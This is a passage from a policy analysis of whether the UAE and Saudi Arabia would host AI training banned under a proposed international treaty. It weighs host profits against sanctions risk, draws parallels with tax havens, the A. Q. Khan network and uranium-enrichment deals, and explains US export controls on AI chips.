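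Every American project that moves to the Gulf gives the host more lawful income to lose if it is caught hosting banned training. But punishing the host would also hurt the American companies that depend on the same data centers, so the United States could become less likely to do it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could become dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse.

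### When the premium would be enough

A host that cares only about money should accept a banned tenant if

G > p × L

A host would expect to gain from a banned training run if it thought the probability of being caught and punished, p, was below the break-even level of G ÷ L. G is the extra profit from the banned run, compared with renting the same chips to lawful customers. L is the value of the lawful business and chip supply that the host would lose if the parties caught and punished it.

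A training run on 35,000 chips for 165 days would use about 139 million chip-hours (35,000 × 165 × 24). At Nebius's B300 price of $9.50 an hour, a lawful tenant would pay about $1.3 billion. Nobody knows what premium a banned tenant would pay, because no such market exists. If it paid double, G would also be about $1.3 billion, since the host's costs are about the same for either tenant.

If punishment would cost the host only the lawful rent on those same 35,000 chips for three years, L is about $8.7 billion and the break-even probability is 15%. If the host would instead lose lawful business on 100,000 chips, about as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold, L is about $25 billion and the break-even probability is 5%. The table also covers two other assumed premiums.

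| Assumed premium over lawful rent | Extra profit G | Break-even p, losing three years' rent on 35,000 chips | Break-even p, losing three years' rent on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.7 billion | 8% | 3% |
| 100% | $1.3 billion | 15% | 5% |
| 300% | $4.0 billion | 45% | 16% |

The rental price makes no difference to these percentages. At GPUTable's $4.31, G and L would both shrink by more than half and the ratio would stay the same. The percentages depend on the premium and on how much lawful computing the host puts at risk for each hour of banned computing. The dollar figures are probably too high, since anyone renting 35,000 chips for months would negotiate a discount, and L doesn't subtract running costs. The three-year period is also a guess. Some companies count on six years of useful life from a chip, which would roughly halve the percentages, but a punished host could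 still rent to its own citizens and to other non-parties, which would raise them.

A fall in lawful rents after the ban could change the result much more. If lawful tenants paid only $4.31 an hour while the banned tenant still offered $19, twice the Nebius price, the break-even probability for the 35,000-chip loss would rise from 15% to about 51%. A host with empty halls would have little to lose and might be desperate for a customer. The drafters of a ban should therefore want inference in the Gulf to stay profitable, which is an argument against restricting it more than safety requires.

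Here p is the chance that the parties both detect a run and punish the host. If they have a 90% chance of detecting a run of this size but only a 10% chance of punishing one they detect, p is 9%. In the table's 100% row, the host would then come out ahead if it risked only the smaller loss, but behind if it risked the larger one. A state that refused to join and hosted the run openly would almost certainly be detected, so it would be betting entirely that the parties would be unwilling to act.

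The real L could be far larger than three years of rent. G42 and Core42 can buy advanced American chips without a license only until 6 April 2027, and Washington can end the arrangement sooner, according to EnterpriseAM. Humain plans to sign up customers before it builds and to use their contracts to raise money, as EnterpriseAM reported in October, so losing its lawful tenants would also make new sites harder to finance. The United States could freeze Gulf investments in American companies. The Gulf states also hope their AI partnerships will give Washington a reason to defend them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. That protection is hard to price, but a government under missile attack would probably value it at more than $1.3 billion.

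War also makes a large premium less likely. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon has since exhausted every option for recovering data stored in Bahrain that customers had not moved out beforehand, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Insurance costs have risen sharply, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments that give land, energy or money to AI companies helping Iran's enemies. A banned tenant would risk losing more in an attack than an ordinary one, because it would have trouble finding a safe and legal place elsewhere to keep copies of its work.

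Those who expect defection could reply that a tenant could offer more than rent by paying in shares. Anthropic's existing investors expect the company to be worth $1.5 trillion or more when it goes public, according to EnterpriseAM. A 2% stake at that value would be worth $30 billion, enough to outweigh the larger loss in the table even if punishment were certain. This is the best version of the profit argument, but a valuation like Anthropic's assumes customers in the United States, Europe and other rich countries, which would mostly be parties to the ban. A company that broke the ban could sell only to non-parties or secret buyers. Its shares might still be worth a great deal if the model could make money without selling access, for example by trading on financial markets or designing new drugs. Nobody can estimate that value with any confidence, and a host would have to trust an untested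 company to deliver it before the sanctions began to hurt.

### What tax havens did

Countries have sold exemptions from other countries' rules for more than a century. *Tax havens and the commercialisation of state sovereignty* (Palan, 2002) describes dozens of microstates that serve as addresses for companies and as places to book transactions for London, Tokyo and New York. They sell sovereignty, the right to decide what is legal on their own territory. The business can support a small state. The Cayman Islands charge $500 to register a trust and $500 a year after that, and their offshore sector supplied 33% of their tax revenue in 2020, according to Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens*.

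Palan's *History of tax havens* traces how different places developed the tax haven strategy piece by piece, often for reasons that had little to do with its eventual use. A haven for AI training could start the same way, for example if a host set up "digital embassies" for foreign governments' data and later opened them to commercial tenants.

The Gulf states match only part of the usual profile of a tax haven. Dharmapala and Hines (2006), in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, found that havens are typically rich, well governed and small, often with fewer than a million people. For a country of that size, improving the quality of government from Brazil's level to Portugal's raised the estimated chance of being a haven from 24% to 63%, probably because low taxes attract much more investment where investors trust the authorities. Trust would matter even more to an AI developer, because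 a host could seize its model as well as its money. A banned developer would therefore look for an orderly, wealthy host, and Abu Dhabi would be a natural choice. But the UAE has over ten million people, Saudi Arabia has more than thirty million, and both have large oil revenues, so neither needs the income from banned training the way a tiny island might.

A tax haven is also cheaper to set up than a training haven. It can serve thousands of customers with a legislature, a registry and some lawyers, while a training haven needs tens of thousands of imported chips for a single customer. The parties to a ban could not stop a small country from legalizing the training, but they could refuse to sell it the chips.

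Tax havens have given in to pressure, but slowly. In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began a campaign against what it called harmful tax competition. Eden and Kudrle argue that it treated havens as "renegade states", whose defiance weakens a system of rules. By 2004, according to Dharmapala and Hines, 33 countries and territories had promised more openness, while Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco still refused. The last of these five came off the OECD's blacklist in 2009. Many havens had made their promises conditional on OECD members accepting the same rules, and a Gulf state could likewise insist on proof that America and China had stopped advanced AI training.

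In 2010 Congress passed a stronger measure, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), under which a foreign bank must report accounts that belong to Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. The penalty made refusal too expensive for any bank that handled American investments, so Washington did not have to find each hidden account itself. More than 100 countries and territories, including Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and the UAE, agreed to cooperate.

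The tax havens became less useful for hiding Americans' money but went on selling low taxes, which remained legal. This supports those who expect compliance, because a Gulf host could similarly drop banned training and keep its inference business. But a bank that hid accounts until 2014 and then reported them had done limited damage, whereas if a host complied only after one successful training run, the model would already exist.

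### Dubai's record

Dubai's part in the nuclear trade is a closer parallel in one respect, because it involved dangerous equipment on Emirati soil. From the late 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani nuclear engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan and his associates sold technology for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They used companies in Dubai to place orders and disguise where goods were going. One of Khan's partners there, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The parts passed through Dubai on their way to Libya, and in October 2003 Western governments had the ship carrying them, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy.

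No public evidence shows that the Emirati government directed this trade. Dubai made its money by letting goods move through its port and free zones quickly and with few questions, which helped Khan's network as well as thousands of honest traders. Dubai earned almost nothing extra from the nuclear shipments, but p in the formula must have looked close to zero. The same could happen with a host that rents out computing and never checks how its tenants use it.

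The punishment was mild. The United States did not impose sanctions on the UAE, but in February 2007 the Commerce Department proposed a special category for countries through which controlled goods were leaking, and the UAE was an obvious candidate. The UAE adopted an export control law that August. The timing suggests that the American threat helped, though a United Nations resolution had required such laws since 2004. By the end of 2009, the two countries had a nuclear cooperation agreement in force, in which the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium itself. An Emirati official could reasonably conclude that Washington will forgive a valuable partner that corrects the problem after being caught.

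The UAE responded faster to pressure over money laundering. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, put the country on its "grey list" of places with serious weaknesses. Grey listing brings no automatic sanctions, but it leads foreign banks to check transactions more closely. Emirati authorities increased inspections, fines and cooperation with foreign investigators, and FATF removed the country from the list in February 2024. FATF based that decision on whether the UAE had completed the steps it asked for, not on how much dirty money still passed through Dubai.

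The UAE has therefore been willing to change profitable practices when they threatened its access to American technology or international banking. It has usually done so after outsiders complained, and it took nearly two years to satisfy FATF. Someone with 35,000 chips could train Grok 4 four times in that period.

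## Would they host it for prestige, independence or security?

A government that expected to lose money on banned training might still want the model for prestige, independence or security. A secret training run would bring no prestige, because other people have to see the achievement. For independence, the run would have to produce AI that no foreign government or company could switch off. For security, it would have to give the government an advantage over rivals or a stronger tie to a protector.

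### National models

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both paid for AI models that are a source of national pride. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute named its model Falcon, after the national bird, and in 2023 two versions, one after the other, led a popular ranking of models that anyone can download. Falcon was partly a foreign achievement, since engineers from the French company LightOn worked on it with the institute's staff, and most of its training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that an American non-profit gives away.

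The UAE's AI model K2 Think has become more local. The first version was built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The second, released in January 2026, is built on a model that Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained itself. But the university's model-building institute also has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, and under a ban the American and French governments would have to stop staff there from helping with a banned training run.

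Saudi Arabia's national model is ALLaM, which powers Humain Chat. The government's data and AI authority started it, and Humain now develops it. Several early versions were based on the American company Meta's Llama 2 and trained further on Arabic text. The authority also trained a small version from scratch, with 7 billion parameters, on 5.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The small ALLaM would have been legal under the MIRI draft if the American and Chinese inspectors had approved it. Falcon 180B would have been illegal, since its training used nearly four times as much compute as the main limit allows. Refining foreign models would mostly stay legal, because the draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. For a model the size of the first K2 Think, that is enough for about 520 billion tokens, or some five million books. The Gulf states could therefore keep producing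 good Arabic models under a ban, but the UAE would have to accept that Falcon 180B, its best-known AI achievement, was now the kind of model it had promised not to train.

Because a ban would stop American and Chinese developers, a Gulf laboratory that kept training could eventually own the strongest model in the world. This is the best prestige argument for defection, but the laboratory would gain that prestige only if it announced the model.

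Governments have won admiration at home for doing things other countries tried to prevent. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and made the anniversary a national holiday. India also tested that year, and a decade later it had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But both governments mainly wanted the bomb for security, and they could make more bombs without American parts. The Gulf governments are also trying to impress a different audience of investors, airlines, sports leagues and foreign engineers, who would be harder to attract to a country under sanctions.

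A host seeking prestige might train a model in secret, then try to avoid punishment by claiming that its researchers had found a more efficient method and stayed under the limit. The claim would not be absurd, since methods do improve quickly. But inspectors could ask to see the method and repeat part of the training, and they would start with any unusually good model from a laboratory with no history of such work.

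Rivalry between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh could make either government less cautious. In *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, the Israeli researcher Zalayat (2026) writes that Saudi Arabia wants to rank third in AI, behind only the United States and China. He thinks it may overtake the UAE within a few years because it is spending more. The two compete for the same companies and skilled workers, and their rivalry extends to the conflicts in Sudan and Yemen. If one of them announced a banned model, the other would find it hard not to respond. Before any announcement, the rivalry might help inspectors, because an official in either country who heard of a secret training run in the other could damage a competitor by telling Washington.

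### A leading role inside the ban

The UAE has already gained prestige from hosting an international body whose purpose conflicts with its main export. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) began in Bonn in January 2009 to promote renewable power. Within six months its members agreed to put its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, the capital of a major oil exporter with almost no renewable power of its own. Emirati diplomats had campaigned worldwide to host the agency, and their government had offered free offices and $350 million in loans for renewable projects in poorer countries. About 170 countries now belong to IRENA.

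The UAE could offer to host the technical body that would run an AI ban, or a center that trains its inspectors. This would give it a visible international role, which a secret training run could not. It would also make cheating more embarrassing, since the violation would be in the inspectors' home city. Saudi Arabia would probably want something comparable, and negotiators have divided such institutions among countries before. When Abu Dhabi got the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Germany got an innovation center in Bonn and Austria got a liaison office in Vienna.

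IRENA is an easy case, however, because it gives advice and publishes statistics and can't tell a member to pump less oil. The UAE has substantially expanded its oil production capacity since 2009. It would be much less comfortable hosting a body that could switch off Emirati chips, and Austria's experience hosting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna suggests that the host gets little say over what the inspectors do. The UAE would be accepting limits on an industry it cares about in return for the headquarters and some status. It might still agree, but hosting IRENA doesn't show that it would.

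### AI that nobody else can switch off

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off all its customers from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company post quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order also covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic said the government had cited national security without giving details.

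CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off Americans too, to be sure of complying. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days. Few organizations can have come to depend on it in that time, and the suspension was brief. But the suspension showed foreign governments that buy American AI how quickly Washington could cut off their access.

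Having the data center at home would not have protected Emiratis' access to the model. The order applied to people by nationality, so Emiratis would have lost access whether they used a copy in Abu Dhabi or in Texas. The same kind of order could cut off Emirati users of the models that OpenAI plans to run at Stargate UAE.

Gulf officials and analysts call their answer to this problem AI sovereignty, and they disagree about how much they need. Zalayat says that in its strongest form it means controlling the money, expertise, models and data with as little foreign dependence as possible. He quotes the Emirati economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, who compared AI to defense spending and said in 2025 that "AI is a sovereignty for every single nation". Zalayat also notes that Microsoft suspended some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military in September 2025 under pressure over the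 war in Gaza. A supplier can therefore cut off a customer even when the supplier's own government has not asked it to.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute has a more modest view of sovereignty. He told EnterpriseAM that it is "a spectrum of growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep". He thinks the Gulf can move along that spectrum by making itself part of America's computing network. The United States would then depend on the Gulf too, and a supplier that depends on its customer will hesitate to cut it off. But G42 and Core42 would have to become American companies for their license-free access to chips to continue automatically after April 2027, and the US rule does not specify what that involves.

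Neither version clearly requires banned training. The cheapest protection against another June 12 is a model that a government can download and run on its own chips. Nobody can withdraw it afterwards, and running it would stay legal under the MIRI draft. Such models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so a government that wanted the best AI under its sole control would still have a reason to train. But it would still depend on its chip suppliers, who would probably stop selling to it, and the chips it had would wear out within a few years.

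Independence is a better reason to stay out of the ban than to break it. A country that joined would have to send foreign inspectors a list of its chips every 90 days and ask American and Chinese officials for permission to train even another small model like ALLaM. A government could find this humiliating without planning to train a frontier model. It might refuse to sign, keep its data centers and do nothing that the ban forbids, but other countries would have to decide whether to believe that it was not training one.

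### Protection and fear

The Gulf states rely on the United States to defend them. In 2026, Iran attacked virtually every country in the region, according to the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation*, and Emirati data centers were among the targets. Saudi Arabia and the UAE shoot down missiles with American Patriot and THAAD interceptors. A frontier model might help them with hacking, intelligence or weapons design, but it wouldn't replace those interceptors. A government that lost American protection because it hosted banned training would be less safe for years, even if the training worked.

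Gulf rulers had begun to doubt American protection well before 2026. Zalayat traces the doubt to 2019, when Iran attacked oil facilities in eastern Saudi Arabia and the United States did not respond. In his account, the rulers concluded that oil no longer guaranteed American help, and partly for that reason they hope data centers will. If the United States led a ban, hosting banned training would undermine that plan, while lawful data centers with many American customers would serve it much better.

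That reasoning depends on the protector wanting the ban to hold. If Washington or Beijing signed it but decided to cheat, a friendly host would be a useful place to hide the work, and a government that needed protection would find it hard to refuse. In 2002 and 2003, Poland let the CIA hold prisoners at a secret site on its territory, although Polish and international law forbade what happened there. Poland had recently joined NATO and wanted to be a close American ally. A Gulf state could host a secret training run for a similar reason. This is perhaps the most plausible security motive for hosting, because the host would be pleasing its protector instead of defying it.

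Saudi Arabia is also looking for other protectors. It has a mutual defense pact with Pakistan, whose defense minister said that his country's nuclear program "will be made available" to the kingdom if needed, according to PBS News' *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. On August 7, 2026, it signed another with both Turkey and Pakistan, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026). If Riyadh trusts these pacts, it has less reason to fear angering the United States. But neither Turkey nor Pakistan makes advanced AI chips, so they could not replace the United States as a supplier.

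A host might also train advanced AI because it expected someone else to. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". It would be natural for him to think about AI the same way.

How much this matters depends on who breaks the ban first. If the United States or China did, a Gulf state could not keep up, because even all of Stargate UAE would be small compared with the computing power either could use. The sensible response would be to ask the winner for a share. Gulf states would fear a training run by Iran more, but Iran would have great difficulty getting enough chips. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are the most likely to react to each other, since they are at roughly the same level and each could hope to match the other's run.

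A cautious government would probably stop short of training but keep the ability to start. It could collect chips for inference, hire good engineers and store training data. Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* expects some governments to hedge this way with nuclear technology as confidence in American protection declines. Hedging with AI would look exactly like running a successful data center business. A state with 35,000 modern chips and a capable team would stay about half a year from a model like Grok 4 without breaking any rule.

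The security argument for hosting the training assumes that a superintelligent AI would obey whoever built it. MIRI's researchers think nobody yet knows how to ensure this. A Gulf ruler who agreed with them would not want superintelligence built in his own country or a rival's and would want the ban to succeed, while one who disagreed would see a weapon that his neighbors had promised not to build. The argument therefore depends more on whether Gulf leaders believe the reason for the ban than on missiles and alliances.

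### The UAE and uranium enrichment

Both states have already had to decide whether to give up a dangerous technology, uranium enrichment, in exchange for access to a useful one, nuclear power. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily. Uranium enriched to up to 5% can fuel an ordinary power reactor, and at around 90% it is suitable for a bomb. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the United States has long tried to stop new countries from acquiring them.

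The UAE gave up uranium enrichment in 2009. It wanted nuclear power, and American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before US companies can sell reactors or major parts. Article 7 of the Emirati agreement prohibits enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, according to a hearing record from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2010). The UAE also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places at shorter notice and look for undeclared activities.

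The Emirati government treated its renunciation as a source of pride. The UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) called the agreement a "global gold standard", a name still in use. The practical benefits were also large. A South Korean group built four reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

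The UAE can ask to renegotiate its nuclear agreement with the United States if another state in the region receives more favorable terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The issue came up in 2015, when the nuclear accord with Iran let Tehran keep some enrichment. Ed Royce, an American congressman, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its promise not to enrich uranium. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position, according to an Associated Press report in Dawn. The UAE did not start enriching.

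### Why Saudi Arabia held out

Saudi Arabia refused the same terms. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*, it said in 2008 that it intended to buy its nuclear fuel abroad, but it consistently refused when Washington demanded, after the Emirati agreement, that it renounce enrichment as well. It also refused the Additional Protocol. Talks under three American presidents failed. Saudi officials pointed out that they could turn to China or Russia, whose conditions might be looser.

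In July 2026 Washington conceded both points. The new agreement would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to 5% if the two governments agree after a two-year study, and to 20% after a further study. The IAEA would have extra powers only at sites in the cooperation with the United States. If the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

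The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was not yet in force in early December. Trump sent it to Congress on August 24, and it takes effect after a 90-day review period unless Congress blocks it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that it will take effect later in December. Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the next Congress could still obstruct the deal in practice.

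People who expect defection will notice that holding out worked for Saudi Arabia. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have made both conditions compulsory for the country, but as secretary of state he defended an agreement without either. A Saudi negotiator facing an AI ban might reasonably expect the United States to follow its first offer with a better one. An Emirati negotiator might conclude that his country had signed too early, and insist on another clause that gives it whatever its neighbor gets.

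But a country can hold out for better terms without breaking the rules. Saudi Arabia has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout, and the Arms Control Association, a critic of the new agreement, writes that there is no evidence the kingdom has violated the treaty. Saudi Arabia still has no enrichment plant. It also has no power reactors, while the UAE has four, so its long refusal set back its nuclear power program. Delay would do more harm with AI, because chips that a country could not buy in 2027 would be nearly obsolete by the time it got better terms.

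Saudi Arabia's record on inspections is more worrying. It kept an old arrangement meant for countries with almost no nuclear material, despite repeated IAEA requests to change it, and agreed to full safeguards only in 2024. The US government acknowledged in its assessment of the new agreement that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". AI chips are dual-use, so this gap would matter for a ban as well. Riyadh might accept a limit on training more easily than it would accept foreign inspectors with the right to search for undeclared sites.

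### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The UAE promised not to acquire centrifuges, so any centrifuge found there would prove a violation. A party to an AI ban, however, would keep tens of thousands of chips and promise to use them only in certain ways. The Saudi nuclear agreement is closer to the AI case, because the United States might build and run an enrichment plant there as a "black box", keeping the technology from Saudi staff. American companies are to run the machines at Stargate UAE in much the same way. The American think tank FDD (2026) warns that Saudi Arabia could spy on such a plant or seize it, and that a future president might then have to destroy it. Stargate UAE raises the same worry, but whoever seized it would have working chips immediately.

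A nuclear program also gives other countries more time to react than a data center does. Even with help, Saudi Arabia would need years to build an enrichment plant, and then more time to make a weapon. The chips in a finished data center could pass the MIRI draft's main limit within hours. Inspectors can weigh and seal enriched uranium, but someone can copy a trained model onto a few disks and take it out of the country.

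The UAE gave up little by renouncing uranium enrichment, because it can buy equally good reactor fuel from several suppliers. Under an AI ban, it could rent or download existing models but could not buy more advanced ones anywhere, which would be a greater loss if it believed they would transform its economy. Its willingness to renounce enrichment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears of how it would respond to an AI ban.

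In one respect, a ban on advanced AI training would be easier for Gulf leaders to accept than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them, which many governments resent. The training ban would bind the United States and China too, so Gulf leaders would be giving up something the strongest countries had also given up, provided they believed that both had really stopped.

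## What suppliers can do by withholding new chips

A Gulf government cannot make the chips it would need for banned training. It has to buy them through a supply chain that a few companies control, and the United States can block almost every link. Washington therefore has great power over a host's future plans, but much less over the chips the host already has. Existing stocks can matter because 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s are enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in about half a year.

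### Why so few companies supply the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. TSMC also makes AMD's AI chips and the ones that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It prints the finest patterns on its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

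A buyer that Washington cuts off from Nvidia therefore has few alternatives. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, for training. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm, which are also American, need the same US approvals. A Gulf state could afford to build its own factory, but construction would take years, and the factory could not make leading chips without ASML's machines.

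The concentration of suppliers doesn't prevent every leak. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose order matched the chip. A manufacturer can therefore be wrong about where its chips are going, even when it has strong reasons to obey the rules.

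### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

American export law applies even to a chip that TSMC ships directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the law covers goods of US origin, goods leaving the United States, foreign goods with more than a small share of American content (usually 25%), and some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment.

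This last provision, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips. It can cover an item that a foreign company makes entirely abroad with no American parts, if the company used American designs, design software or American-designed machines, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. Nvidia's chips meet several of these conditions. In December 2024 Washington extended the same approach to foreign chipmaking machines bound for China or blacklisted factories. A ban could extend the rule to any state that refused to join.

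TSMC and ASML obey Washington because they cannot work without American technology and customers. Washington could therefore stop most shipments to a host even if Taiwan and the Netherlands had not signed the ban, although their help would make this easier. Buying finished servers from a third country would not get around the rule, because a foreign-made AI chip remains under US control even inside a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026).

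### From the 2023 license rule to the 2025 approvals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, closed some of the ways around those limits. The new rules required licenses for 43 countries, mainly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

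BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in group D:4, which BIS had created over concerns about missile technology, and the 2023 rule used the same group for AI chips. Washington had already acted more quietly, through a notice to one company. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain licenses for some customers in the Middle East.

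In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month, the United States and the UAE agreed on an AI cooperation framework. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the framework would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

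Chip exports still required licenses under the framework. The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Neither Gulf government has said how many of those chips have arrived.

### The UAE has a status, Saudi Arabia has a license

BIS began treating the two countries differently on 10 July 2026, when it removed the UAE from the missile group and put it in Country Group A:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rest of A:5 consists of NATO members and other close allies. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which countries coordinate limits on sensitive goods.

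Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE but exempted the buyers on a list. The list includes eight American companies and, until 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42.

The list also includes Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, and their exemption has no end date. This deserves more attention than the G42 deadline because the armed forces would be an obvious place to train a banned model if an Emirati government wanted to, and they can now buy the best American chips without asking Washington about each purchase. The exemption does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or bodies that depend on government grants, so it may not cover every government laboratory.

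Saudi Arabia has no such status. It still depends on licenses, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi license "may be ephemeral". She points to the UAE's closer defense ties with the United States and to the American export control officer who works there. Both countries have had links with China that worried Congress, so their China links do not clearly explain why the United States treats them differently.

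The Emirati status mainly reverses what happens when Washington does nothing. Chips continue to arrive while officials delay a decision about the Emirati armed forces or OpenAI's Emirati sites, whereas no chips go to Saudi Arabia under a new license until officials decide on it. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration over companies such as G42. The April deadline could return G42 and Core42 to the old position.

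The difference would matter less if Washington were determined to enforce a ban. Congress exempted export control rules from the usual public notice and comment period, and the July rule took effect on the day BIS released it for public inspection. BIS could remove the UAE from the list just as quickly. According to the Federal Register, even a buyer on the list needs a license if BIS has restricted a particular use or user. The legal steps are simple, so the main obstacle would be the political damage from acting against a partner.

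### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad because BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since this was a service and the provider shipped nothing to the customer. On 16 November, BIS released a rule to close this route. The rule took effect three days later as section 744.24 of the export regulations. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced AI on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

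Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center anywhere outside the United States that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or one of 23 other countries that Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists, including Russia and Iran. None of these countries is a Gulf monarchy.

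An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as a single system. A Chinese company cannot avoid it by hiring a middleman either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them or supplies them.

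Suppliers have to check that their data center customers know who rents the chips and who owns or controls those tenants. If a data center cannot or will not give enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. At a place like Oxagon, the Saudi government, DataVolt and Nebius might each know only part of what a tenant was doing. If Nebius did not know enough about a tenant, the rule would give Nvidia a reason to stop delivering chips.

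The rule also covers chips that a data center received before it took effect. If an operator later gives a restricted customer access above the limit, BIS treats this as a new "transfer" that needs permission. The operator is responsible even if it did not import the chips, and American-owned data centers have no exemption, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

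This control also applies to Emirati buyers on the July list. Other buyers in the UAE still need an ordinary license for their chips, but BIS will presume that it should approve their applications, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule also introduced licensing in five other countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

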